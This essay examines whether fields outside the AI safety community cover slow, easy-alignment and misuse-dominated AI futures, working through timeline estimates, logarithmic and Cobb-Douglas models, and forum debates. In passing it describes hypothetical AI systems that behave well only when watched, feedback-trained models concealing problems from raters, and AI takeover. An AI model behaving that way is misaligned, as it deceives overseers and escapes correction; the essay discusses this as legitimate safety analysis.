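# Do other fields cover the AI futures that safety researchers discount?

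## Which AI futures does leverage reasoning discount?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some researchers in the field have the stated purpose of preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, such as a system taking control away from humanity or someone using a model to help engineer a pandemic. These researchers and their funders make up the AI safety community. The community is small, and nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive or what it will be like, so its members have to choose which possible futures to prepare for.

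Many safety researchers choose which AI futures to work on by leverage. Leverage is how much one expects a given effort to improve the outcome if a particular future comes about, regardless of how likely that future is. Researchers usually call these futures "worlds". A world is a type of possible AI future, defined by its speed, the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to do what their operators intend) and the main source of danger.

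Under this reasoning, a likely world can receive little effort. Suppose a funder can pay a hundred researchers and expects either a slow world, with a probability of 75 percent, or a fast one, with 25 percent. She thinks that if all hundred prepared for the fast world and it came, they would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If they prepared for the slow world and it came, they would lower it by only 0.1 points, because by then governments would have taken the obvious precautions themselves. Weighted by probability, preparing for the fast world lowers the risk by 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 points, and preparing for the slow one lowers it by 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 points. If she also assumes diminishing returns, with gains that grow with the logarithm of the number of researchers, she should divide the hundred in proportion to those two products, with about 77 on the fast world and 23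 on the slow one.

This result depends on the tenth of a point, which is a guess about what other people will do. If governments do little, and the hundred could have lowered the risk in the slow world by half a point, the product for that world rises to 0.375 and the best split becomes 60 on the slow world and 40 on the fast one. The funder had at first assumed coverage, meaning work by another field that lowers the danger in a world enough to reduce the value of extra safety effort there.

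### Three discounted worlds

Safety researchers discount slow futures, in which AI takes a decade or more to transform society and institutions see problems before they become critical. Ministries, companies and universities will have had years to start working on those problems, so one more researcher adds little. Much of the work to prepare for a late arrival can also wait, and preparing for an early one is more urgent.

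In an easy-alignment world, ordinary commercial and academic methods are enough to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Companies would pay for those methods even without a safety community, because an assistant that ignores instructions is hard to sell.

In a misuse-dominated world, the greatest harm comes from people using AI that obeys them. Safety researchers usually discount this world because states already employ people to stop criminals and terrorists, with budgets and legal powers that no research nonprofit will ever have. That reason applies to outsider misuse, which is misuse by people who are not meant to have the capability. It is much weaker for authorized misuse, where the harm comes from those who legitimately control the AI, such as a government or a company's leaders, and the state may be the culprit.

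### Short, medium and long timelines

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development, when AI systems do all the work of building better AI systems. Taylor and MacAskill published it on 22 January through Forethought, a research organization that studies how the transition to advanced AI might go, and labeled it a rough research note.

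If that happens by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading American labs to get there first, in a world much like the present one. Governments and most industries would have adopted little AI, the United States would have made no major public investment in safety research, and there would be no binding international agreement. Capabilities would then improve quickly, mostly through better software. By 2035 the leader is probably still American, though perhaps a different company or a government project, and China has a substantial chance. AI at today's level would have had a decade to spread through the economy. By 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community would have had two more decades to think and build up money, but it might find little worth funding, either because the field is crowded or because the leading AI work has moved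 to China.

A slow world in the strict sense requires a gradual transformation, not just a late one. Taylor and MacAskill think lateness and gradualness go together, because if each improvement in AI is hard and expensive, full automation arrives later and progress after it is slower.

They then divide a person's possible impact into two kinds. Takeover impact is how much the person can reduce the risk that AI seizes control, multiplied by the value of the future if it does not. Trajectory impact is how much the person can improve a future without a takeover, for instance by preventing an AI-enabled coup, multiplied by the probability that no takeover happens. Arguments about urgency tend to skip the second factor in each, although cutting takeover risk by a percentage point, for example, is worth more if the future without a takeover is better.

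Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities for each date, assuming that AI does not take over. Each cell lists Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

| Estimate in the Forethought note | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
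| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The 2035 scenario scores highest for both, beating 2027 by 29 percent on Taylor's figures and 54 percent on MacAskill's. Cutting takeover risk by one point in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Taylor's product for 2045 seems to contain an arithmetic error. Her four figures multiply to 0.157, which narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 without changing the order. Taylor and MacAskill don't rely heavily on these results, and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first.

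They conclude that efforts against takeover probably have the highest leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away, while efforts to improve a future without takeover probably have the highest leverage if it is 10 or more years away. Within the 2-to-10-year range, they think experienced researchers and policy people who can start today should aim at the early end, because talent is the scarce resource on short timelines. They think funders should aim at the later end, because it takes time to build organizations that can spend billions well. Growth in the wider effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff, also matters. The community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

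The first of these conclusions depends on an assumption about what everyone else will do. Taylor and MacAskill reason that on longer timelines, governments, philanthropists and other institutions will have had more time to notice takeover risk and raise their spending, and will understand the problem better when they do. They conclude that "the world is more likely to adequately address AI takeover risk without our involvement". They support this only by argument and give no case in which institutions responded in time to a comparable warning. Their expectation is reasonable, and looking at the institutions could confirm or undermine it.

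They expect slow progress to help most with challenges that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. They rank catastrophic risks such as pandemics and war first, followed by concentration of power, damage to how societies form beliefs, and corruption of human values. For misuse, this ranking suggests that other fields will cover a terrorist with a pathogen well and a ruler with an obedient army of machines less well. Taylor's figures for power concentration are consistent with this. She puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at about 22 percent on the 2027 timeline and 7 percent on the 2045 one, which looks like slow institutions doing their job. But she also gives China a 50 percent chance of decisive dominance by 2045, with about a 50 percent chance of extreme concentration if it gets there, and the overall risk is about the same on both timelines.

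The same premise also raises the value of some work in slow worlds. If others will handle takeover, the future is more likely to survive, so work to improve it becomes more valuable. The discount should therefore apply only to the problem that others are expected to solve, not to slow worlds as a whole.

### A balanced portfolio and a reply

Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded the charity Giving What We Can with MacAskill, argued in *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) that because experts still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, everyone should give weight to a wide range of dates. His own median is 2038. In the essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March, he recommends a portfolio of work that covers the whole range but leans somewhat toward early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. He thinks governments and academics lean that way too little. People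 already working on AI risk lean that way strongly, and he thinks they may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he isn't sure because the full portfolio is hard to see.

He fears the community underrates work that needs five years or more to have an effect, such as founding a research field, training students, writing a book or rising through a government department. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He grants that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favors work that has an effect soon, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the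 best about half the time.

Ord also describes how unfamiliar the world of 2035 could be. People who warned about AI risk may have lost their standing by then, because so many years had passed without the disaster they talked about. This counts against the idea that slow worlds look after themselves, since institutions would have more warning but also more reason to stop listening.

The main reply in the comments came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt agrees with many of Ord's points but thinks most people, or at least most of the community's skilled labor, should focus on short timelines. He thinks short timelines offer more leverage, partly because they are neglected. He also argues that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little, and that people think better about what is close and concrete. Short timelines are also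 riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work do more good where the risk is higher. He considers early dates considerably more likely than Ord does, and puts the odds of full automation of AI research within five years at about even.

The claim about riskier worlds is the most doubtful of these. Effort matters most where the outcome could go either way, and a very fast world could be so dangerous that a few hundred more people would barely change the odds. Taylor and MacAskill's second factor also counts against the claim, because they estimate that a future saved in 2027 is worth less than one saved in 2035.

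Greenblatt's other argument is harder to dismiss. He expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well to shorter ones. Much technical research is plausibly like that. Developing a method for monitoring today's models, for example, trains the people who will monitor later ones. But nobody can quickly produce a generation of officials who understand AI once it becomes clear that there is time. Taylor and MacAskill similarly say that postponing some work for long timelines has drawbacks, and Greenblatt has written elsewhere that community building, including retreats, gets too little money. He also accepts that if a large share of effort should go to improving the future beyond survival, that share might have the most leverage if timelines are longer, though he is very uncertain and does not currently hold either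 view.

Despite their differences, Ord and Greenblatt agree with the Forethought pair that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later. None of them says much about who will do the later work or exactly what they will do.

### Where the people and the money go

If leverage reasoning governed the field, we would expect most of its people to be preparing for a future in which AI develops quickly and alignment is hard. The counts are too coarse to show whether they are.

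McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, including governance and policy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the total nearly tripled and the non-technical share rose from a quarter to almost half. Slow and misuse-dominated worlds tend to call for policy work, so the shift doesn't look like a move away from those worlds. But McAleese counted people by type of work, not by the future they are preparing for, so an official's adviser drafting emergency plans for 2027 is in the same category as one building an agency for 2040.

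Funding estimates have the same limitation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the largest funder in the field, is on course to more than double its AI safety giving in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller grant-maker, put about 86 percent of its 2025 round into AI. Such figures group grants by funder or cause, which doesn't show which AI futures the grants address. A grant for model testing, for example, could matter in almost any future.

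In June, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) made a sharper claim in *PSA*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. They said that almost nobody in the community works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, which pursues a theoretical program of its founder Paul Christiano, probably a new organization called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. They said most of the others evaluate what models can do, assess risks, study how to contain systems that may be misaligned, work on policy or build demonstrations. Neither author works on alignment, and they did not claim that the pattern is a mistake. They later softened the title, calling the original unnecessarily provocative, and said they had no strong opinion on where exactly to draw the line.

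The two sides describe the same workforce, and their dispute is mostly about who in it counts as doing direct alignment work. One commenter under the post counted a few hundred people, because they expected techniques for supervising, testing and understanding current models to carry over to stronger ones. The same commenter agreed that these incremental methods have drawn much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability, which they thought machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community predictably underrate.

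That workforce suits a world where alignment is easy. People who improve the behavior of current models are doing what would suffice if ordinary methods were enough, so the community is hardly neglecting that world, whatever its members say about leverage. Companies might have paid for the same work anyway, though. Misuse by outsiders also gets attention, because evaluations of what models can do include tests of whether they would help someone build a weapon. Misuse by those in charge has received attention more recently. Taylor and MacAskill note that researchers have analyzed AI-assisted coups publicly and in depth only in the last few years. There is no good count of work on slow worlds, but Ord's impression is that work with a long payoff is scarce, and Greenblatt partly agrees about community building. The premise of neglect is therefore weakest for easy alignment and most plausible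 for slow worlds and misuse by those in charge.

### The other fields

Greenblatt gives a small example of outsiders doing the work. When a federal moratorium threatened to block state AI laws in the United States, a mixed group of organizations successfully lobbied to remove it, against heavy spending by Google, Meta and Amazon. He urged people worried about catastrophic risk to consider jobs at such groups, including Fairplay and Common Sense, which work to protect children. He suspected that such work suffers from low status in his own community.

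Five larger fields arguably cover at least one of the discounted futures each. Mainstream AI labs, which build the most capable models, must make their products follow instructions to sell them. National security bodies, from intelligence agencies to the government institutes that test models for dangerous knowledge, can investigate and stop outsiders who would use AI as a weapon. AI ethics researchers study the harms automated systems already cause, such as discrimination and intrusive surveillance, which would have decades to spread if AI develops slowly. Economists measure AI's effects on jobs, wages and growth, and advise governments on taxes and support for displaced workers. Competition regulators can block mergers and restrain dominant firms, which gives them some influence over how concentrated control of AI becomes.

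## When does another field's work count as coverage?

Most people in those five fields whose work is relevant to a discounted world have another goal in mind. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls this kind of work indirect effort, meaning resources that reach a problem through groups pursuing their own interests or working on something adjacent. Direct effort comes from groups consciously trying to solve the problem.

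Indirect effort can matter more than direct effort. Research on preventing the causes of ageing gets little money and far less than general biomedical research, which 80,000 Hours thinks probably accounts for most of the progress against ageing. 80,000 Hours also warns that indirect effort is hard to measure and that its usefulness for a given problem is even harder to judge.

### Four tests

80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people who want to do good will solve a problem without you. For the discounted worlds, that question splits into four:

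1. Does the field study the danger that matters in that world?
2. Can it act on what it finds?
3. Will it act in time?
4. Would it still act if the politics or the profits changed?

A field can share a topic with the safety community and still study a different danger. Explainability research tries to show people why an AI model reached a decision. A developer who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics estimated in a forum discussion that more than 90 percent of this research has very little value for understanding how models work inside, because its main goal is to increase users' trust. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves that a program meets a written specification, can't help where no specification exists. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that nobody can yet write one for "doesn't manipulate us", or even for "recognizes kittens".

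Some fields can study the right danger but can only publish what they learn. An economist can forecast mass unemployment but can't set taxes, while a competition regulator can try to block a merger. Critch, an AI researcher who in 2020 rated ten research areas by how much they help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, used drug companies as an example of power over an industry. Most companies are not allowed to knowingly develop synthetic viruses without certification, and certified companies must follow standard safety protocols and accept outside audits. Critch thought that in 2020 no comparable rules limited what a technology company could build in its own lab.

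Critch argues that governments find it hard to demand something that looks technically impossible. If a method for meeting the demand is ten years of research away, companies can claim that nobody could comply. That claim is much harder to sustain when the method is only one year away. A field may therefore have to start work long before anyone asks for its results.

Profit reliably motivates a company to fix a problem only while the problem costs it money. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot rewarded only for reducing dust. It might throw out dusty valuables or rip open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want such a robot, so the maker has to fix the problem before selling it. But a robot that behaved well only when its owner was watching would sell until somebody noticed the misbehavior. Political support can vanish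 too, since an agency may lose its budget or legal mandate after an election.

### A model with logarithmic returns

80,000 Hours thinks that returns to work on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort does about the same amount of good. Suppose that d people work on a problem directly and o people in another field work on something related. Let r be the relevance of the other field, meaning the fraction of a safety researcher that one of its members is worth on this problem. The relevance discount is then 1 − r. Total effective effort is d + r×o, the good done grows with its logarithm, and the marginal value of one more safety researcher is proportional to

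1/(d + r×o).

As an illustration, suppose there are 100 safety researchers (d) and 2,000 outsiders (o). If r is 0.01, the outsiders count as 20 safety researchers. Effective effort rises from 100 to 120, and the value of one more safety researcher falls by 17 percent. If r is 0.2, the outsiders count as 400, effective effort rises to 500, and the value falls by 80 percent. The percentage fall always equals the outsiders' share of effective effort, which is 20 out of 120 in the first case and 400 out of 500 in the second.

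The four tests affect different parts of this formula. A field that studies the wrong danger, or can't act on its findings, has a low r. Work that comes too late shouldn't count in o. If only half of the 2,000 finish in time, the 80 percent fall becomes 67 percent.

Unreliability reduces coverage more than one might expect. Suppose everyone in a field would finish in time, but there is an even chance that the whole field drops the subject after an election. Extra safety effort loses 80 percent of its value if the field continues and none if it stops, so the average loss is 40 percent. A funder who counted half the people would estimate a 67 percent loss and put too little into the problem.

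The formula also has weaknesses that better numbers wouldn't fix. Oesterheld (2020) argues that it is hard to infer the value of adding resources to a cause from the amount already invested. Relevance may also change over time. One forum commenter expected general AI research to help with alignment a good deal at first and then less and less, because researchers in a growing field spread out into their own favorite topics.

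The forum user tlevin (2025), in *tlevin's Quick takes*, would rather drop neglectedness from decisions like these and look directly at what existing projects do, whether you could improve on them, and what easy opportunities they have missed. On this view, having many people already working on a problem is also weak evidence that the work is worth doing. Michael Dickens disagreed in a reply, calling neglectedness a strong heuristic. The number of people working in a field seems useful for a first guess at what it leaves undone, but the field's output is better evidence.

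### How much do academics contribute?

A 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the academic contribution to AI safety is large. It objected to counts that included only people explicitly trying to prevent catastrophe. One such count came to $9.09 million and left out anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons.

One estimate of the size of the safety community started with everyone in effective altruism and narrowed the number by interest in AI risk, direct work on it and share of working time. A second estimate, from the same source, was a count of people on overlapping lists. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, 94 people had posted since late 2018, at least 37 of them full-time researchers. An annual review of the field covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. A larger database held 778 names, but many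 of those people were inactive or worked on other risks.

For academia, the author started from 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists working on AI, and then estimated what share of their work would help align very advanced systems:

relevant share = C × CS × SL + S × SL

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and CS is the part of it that also makes current systems safer. S is the share of research aimed at the safety of current systems, and SL is the part of current safety work that carries over to advanced AI. The author admitted that none of these values is obvious. In an invented example with 90,000 researchers, C is 90 percent, CS is 5 percent, S is 2 percent and SL is 10 percent. The relevant share is (C × CS + S) × SL, which is 0.65 percent, or 585 people.

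Finally, the author assumed that a unit of this adjacent work does 80 percent less good than a unit of work aimed at advanced AI, and intended this discount to be very high. In the invented example, the 585 academics then count as 117 safety researchers, roughly as many as the community had. The post similarly concluded that academics contribute at least on the same order as the safety community, even without counting industry, other academic fields or the help that senior professors give junior researchers. The author was confident that the contribution is notable but was not confident in the particular estimates.

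The result depends heavily on the discount. One commenter said that relevant research might be only 10 percent less useful when done without knowing about catastrophic risk, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98 percent. In the invented example, that range makes the 585 academics equivalent to anywhere from 527 safety researchers to 12. The author later summed up the discussion as showing that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound, and that the model could be extremely useful if someone replaced the headcount with any measure of productivity on the real problem.

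Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who later co-founded Redwood Research, gave the post about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that the penalty on outside work should be larger, because alignment probably takes focused attention and people trying to do something else won't help much with the core problems. He also proposed estimating the totals directly, and guessed that the safety community does about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. In the model, that guess would make 2,000 outsiders equivalent to 43 safety researchers, compared with the community's 100. This implies a relevance of about 0.02, or a discount of about 98 percent, and extra safety effort would lose 30 percent of its value.

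Shlegeris gave no list of contributions to support the 70 percent. The post's author liked the idea of weighting by value and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field that way. The post listed nine notable academic contributions from two decades, but its author thought that two pieces of work by the safety community from 2019 alone were more significant than the nine. Shlegeris said this didn't fit the claim about relative productivity. The author replied that the nine were just ones they had happened to come across, and that there were probably many more.

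Both sides were arguing about how to align AI far more capable than today's, and Shlegeris's case for a large discount assumes that this is hard. In an easy-alignment world, the ordinary work of companies and universities is by definition enough. That work's relevance would be close to 1, and 2,000 outsiders would reduce the value of extra safety effort by about 95 percent. So each field's discount has to be estimated separately for each world.

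In another reply, a commenter largely agreed with Shlegeris but said they had always meant that people outside the community would do the work in the future, not that they were doing it now. They added that academia might never get involved, even if industry does. This distinction matters for slow worlds, where the total effort by the time of danger is what counts. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle problems that will get much more effort later, beyond considering where resources are heading.

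In the model, growth in the number of outsiders raises coverage only if they grow faster than the safety community. If relevance is 0.02 and outsiders grow from 2,000 to 10,000 while the community grows from 100 to 200, the loss in the value of extra safety effort rises from 29 to 50 percent. If both groups doubled, it would stay at 29 percent. By McAleese's count, the community nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so outsiders have to grow quickly to keep up.

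The 2020 post predicted that ordinary academic incentives would eventually outstrip the community's work if the trend held, provided people don't announce victory too early and discourage investment. Forecasts of coverage can therefore undermine themselves. The post also said the estimate probably shouldn't change how much priority AI safety gets, because the field would still be tiny compared with the investment in making AI more capable. A commenter noted that almost every cause benefits from outside work, so such work affects the ranking of causes only if some benefit more than others. Similarly, coverage justifies shifting effort from slow worlds to fast ones only if other fields reduce the danger more in the slow ones.

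### Crowded topics can contain neglected problems

Critch's 2020 ratings are more detailed than a headcount of all AI academics. He scored each research area out of 10 for how much it helps prevent extinction-scale catastrophe, and for how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
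|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how agents decide) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with many agents | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
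| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected more people to work on nearly every research area. His average neglect score falls from 6.5 for 2015 to 4.6 for 2020 and 2.8 for 2030. He expected the profitable areas to attract people first. Companies need robust systems to release products, and advertisers have long wanted to know what people prefer.

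But he rated those same areas lowest for helpfulness. He thought progress on robustness and preference learning would mostly let companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving society less time to agree on treaties to govern them. If he is right, even a large, well-funded field can have zero or negative relevance. With r at −0.01, the 2,000 outsiders would cancel out 20 of the 100 safety researchers, and one more safety researcher would be worth 25 percent more than if there were no outsiders.

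A single neglectedness score for a whole research area can mislead. Critch rated fairness research as no longer neglected because many people were excited about it. But he considered fairness research in service of safety for society as a whole to be quite neglected, since hardly anyone was thinking about that. He had a similar worry about interpretability. He expected companies to invest in it because it speeds up their own development, and he might lose enthusiasm for it if all of the work served commercial or military goals.

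### Problems that need each other

The formula adds the two kinds of effort together, so enough work by one group can always make up for missing work by another. That is reasonable when the two kinds of work are substitutes. A comment on the 2020 post gave the example of debate and amplification, two proposals for helping people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If one works, it matters less that nobody developed the other. The same commenter called alignment and robustness complements. A system with the right goals that breaks in unfamiliar conditions is still dangerous, so we probably need to solve both.

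*When causes multiply*, a forum post from 2018, models complements with the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to describe how labor and capital produce goods. In *When causes multiply*, the example is a world that is both economically and culturally destitute. If all its resources go into the economy, the result could be a rich dystopia, and if they all go into culture, people will have beautiful art and die young. The function is

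output = A × x^α × y^β,

where x and y are the efforts on the two problems, A is everything else that matters, and α and β measure how strongly the output responds to each effort. The best split of resources between x and y is α to β.

Let x be work on making AI systems obey their operators and y be work on stopping those operators from abusing them. Set A to 1 and both exponents to one half, so the output is the square root of x times y. The safety community has 100 people on each problem, so the output is 100. Then a commercial field adds 300 people to x, and the output rises to 200. One more person on x is now worth half as much as before, and one more on y is worth twice as much. Someone who lumped the two problems together as "AI safety" and used the logarithmic formula would see effort rise from 200 to 500 and conclude that extra work had lost 60 percent of its value. The community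 should instead move its 100 people from x to y, which would raise the output to about 245.

A commenter on the 2018 post argued that diminishing returns usually matter much more than these multiplicative effects, because a small community can hardly change a global total. For example, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent would be an enormous achievement, but it would raise the value of saving lives from malaria today by only about 1 percent. This is a good argument for poverty and extinction risk, but it is weaker within AI safety, where a company or government can multiply the effort on one problem several times over while the effort on a neighboring problem stays the same.

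### The risk of counting coverage twice

The same forum user who wanted to drop neglectedness later made a proposal that relies on it. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, an essay in a newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving, recommends planning around the dates when the most important decisions about AI will happen, rather than the date when AI reaches some level of ability. It then takes rough shares of decision importance that Greenblatt had endorsed for four periods and weights them by leverage. Relative to 2029 to 2036, it gives the years before 2029 three times the leverage and the years after 2036 one third, then scales the results to add up to 100 percent.

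| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Weighted share | Weighted share if the last multiplier is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 35% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 19% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 15% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 31% |

The period after 2036 has the largest share of important decisions but ends up with the smallest weight. Raising its multiplier from one third to 1 increases its share of the total weight from 13 to about 31 percent.

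The essay applies the weights to a policy master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes a person 40 percent more effective from then until 2036. Without leverage, the degree narrowly wins. Working straight away gets 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points, and studying first gets 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the early multiplier of 3, working gets 90 points, and studying still gets 63. Any early multiplier above 1.2 makes working straight away the better choice, so the exact value hardly matters here.

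It matters much more for slow worlds. The multipliers have weak support. The author took them from median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. The author warned that they could be "totally wrong", but thought the arguments for wider ratios were about as good as those for narrower ones. Multiplier justifies the pattern with two of Greenblatt's arguments, that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later and that it is easier to aim work at the near future.

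The argument about neglect largely assumes that other fields provide coverage. Someone who starts with the 13 percent and cuts it by another two thirds because economists and regulators will be busy in a slow world would count the same outside help twice and end up at about 5 percent. The Forethought note's premise that institutions will respond if they have time creates the same risk of double counting.

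The one third may also include more than coverage. If logarithmic returns were the whole explanation, effective effort would be three times as large after 2036 as in 2029 to 2036, and the safety community could achieve that by itself at its recent rate of growth. Some of the reduction also comes from the difficulty of targeting work at a distant period, which would remain even if no other field did anything. The survey answers can't separate these causes.

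It is safer to replace the help assumed in the multiplier with an estimate for each field. Suppose outside help and everything else contribute equally to the one-third multiplier, so that each multiplies leverage by about 0.58. If the help never comes, the multiplier should be 0.58, and the share for the years after 2036 rises to about 20 percent. If a field passes all four tests, the original 13 percent may be about right, and its work is no reason to go lower because that figure already assumes outside help.

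## If alignment is easy, will mainstream AI labs solve it anyway?

AI companies have a commercial reason to fix the alignment problems that their customers notice. If a coding assistant deletes the wrong files or a customer service bot invents a refund policy, the buyer complains or switches to a rival. If alignment is easy, responding to complaints should be enough to fix such faults, and the companies already have the staff, money and failure records to do it.

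The argument that labs will solve alignment anyway applies only to problems that paying customers can see and care about. A customer who gets exactly what they want from a model may not care what it does to other people.

### What industry does by default

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris described two ways artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, might arrive. In a fast takeoff, AI doesn't matter very much until shortly before AGI, while in a slow takeoff weaker AI is already a very big deal by then. A slow takeoff isn't quite the same as a slow world, since AI could become hugely important several years before AGI and still transform society in less than a decade, but institutions get some warning in both.

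Shlegeris reasoned that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he wrote, so people who already worry about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in weaker systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and companies will assign many people to them. In that case, he thought, safety researchers should try to predict which work industry won't do by default and help with it. He compared this to collaborating across time with a much larger group of future researchers, who he feared would be too careless in some ways and plan too little in others.

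This changed Shlegeris's view of several methods that safety researchers had proposed. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges between them. In amplification, people use current models to help them supervise the next one. Shlegeris had come to think that companies would obviously adopt simple versions of all three. For example, someone checking a new model's answers would naturally ask the old model for help. On this view, the inventors' main contribution was working out how far such methods can go, and he wasn't sure that companies would push them that far.

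Two commenters doubted that even a lot of industrial work would help much. One imagined a company that builds a self-driving car in simulation and patches each bad habit as it appears. After 1,001 patches the car drives well most of the time, but none of the patches helps anyone build a different system. AI like this could spread through the economy and bring us close to AGI without anyone learning anything reusable. The example fits today's language models less well, because a company trains one model for many uses, and a better training method improves the model for all of them.

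The other commenter worried that safety research might not finish in time. Even a slow takeoff would be too fast if it lasted N years and the research took N+1. Hiring more people doesn't always speed up research, and evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win general acceptance. Every developer with a supercomputer would also have to learn and apply the findings, which takes more time.

### Problems customers can't see

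John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed that many alignment problems would show up early in a slow takeoff, but not that this would make the danger more obvious. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, which makes answers that people rate highly more likely. A model that only looks good to the raters gets the same reward as one that is good. Wentworth expected developers to train systems that conceal problems, since a concealed problem looks to the customer like no problem.

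Shlegeris answered that the public would notice. He thought most machine learning researchers agree that Facebook's newsfeed optimizes for clicks in a way people are somewhat unhappy about, largely because they have used it themselves. He said small catastrophes would also make the danger more obvious. He added that many people had become more worried about AI takeover after watching systems get smarter, even though they would never have said beforehand that such systems were impossible.

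Wentworth took up the same example. Facebook has a reason to change what it optimizes when users are unhappy with their feeds, and he recalled that it had done so. An echo chamber is harder to fix because people like seeing only agreeable posts, but others still notice and complain. Wentworth worried about problems that nobody notices, or that nobody traces back to the algorithm. He admitted that he had no widely recognized example, since a widely recognized problem wouldn't be hidden. He also suspected that fixing visible problems creates hidden ones. He said that Facebook tried to reduce misinformation by promoting official accounts of events, but these were often wrong too, and hardly anyone could tell because other official sources made the same mistakes.

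By Wentworth's reasoning, hidden problems should make up a growing share of the problems that remain. Suppose a model has 100 alignment problems, of which customers can see 80. The company fixes 90 percent of the visible ones and happens to fix 10 percent of the others. Complaints fall by 90 percent. Of the 26 problems left, 18 are hidden, so the hidden share has risen from 20 percent to 69 percent. But this reasoning doesn't show how many hidden problems there were to begin with, which is what the two men really disagree about.

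It also means that satisfied customers are weak evidence that alignment is easy, because complaints would also fall if alignment were hard and customers couldn't see the hard parts. Better evidence has to come from people who deliberately look for problems, so the next thing to check is whether the companies do that.

### What companies study

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, objected to a different part of Shlegeris's post. He wrote that, by most reasonable definitions of alignment, people who aren't motivated by existential risk already do most of the research, as the 2020 headcount estimate also suggested. Someone could deny this by counting only work that will carry over to superintelligent AI, but Krueger replied that it isn't obvious what will carry over, and that the safety community had been too quick to dismiss methods that look like hacks. Counting only work by people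 who worry about catastrophe would make the argument circular. When another participant asked for good examples, one reply said the relevant point was the narrower one that people who don't worry about catastrophe are already doing the kind of alignment research that would become more common in a slow takeoff.

Surveys of published papers can test part of this, and one indicates that five large AI companies were not avoiding safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of the five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or at one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It classifies 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research,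 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. When each institution is credited only with its share of a paper's authors, safety made up about 16 percent of the companies' output and 12 percent of the universities'.

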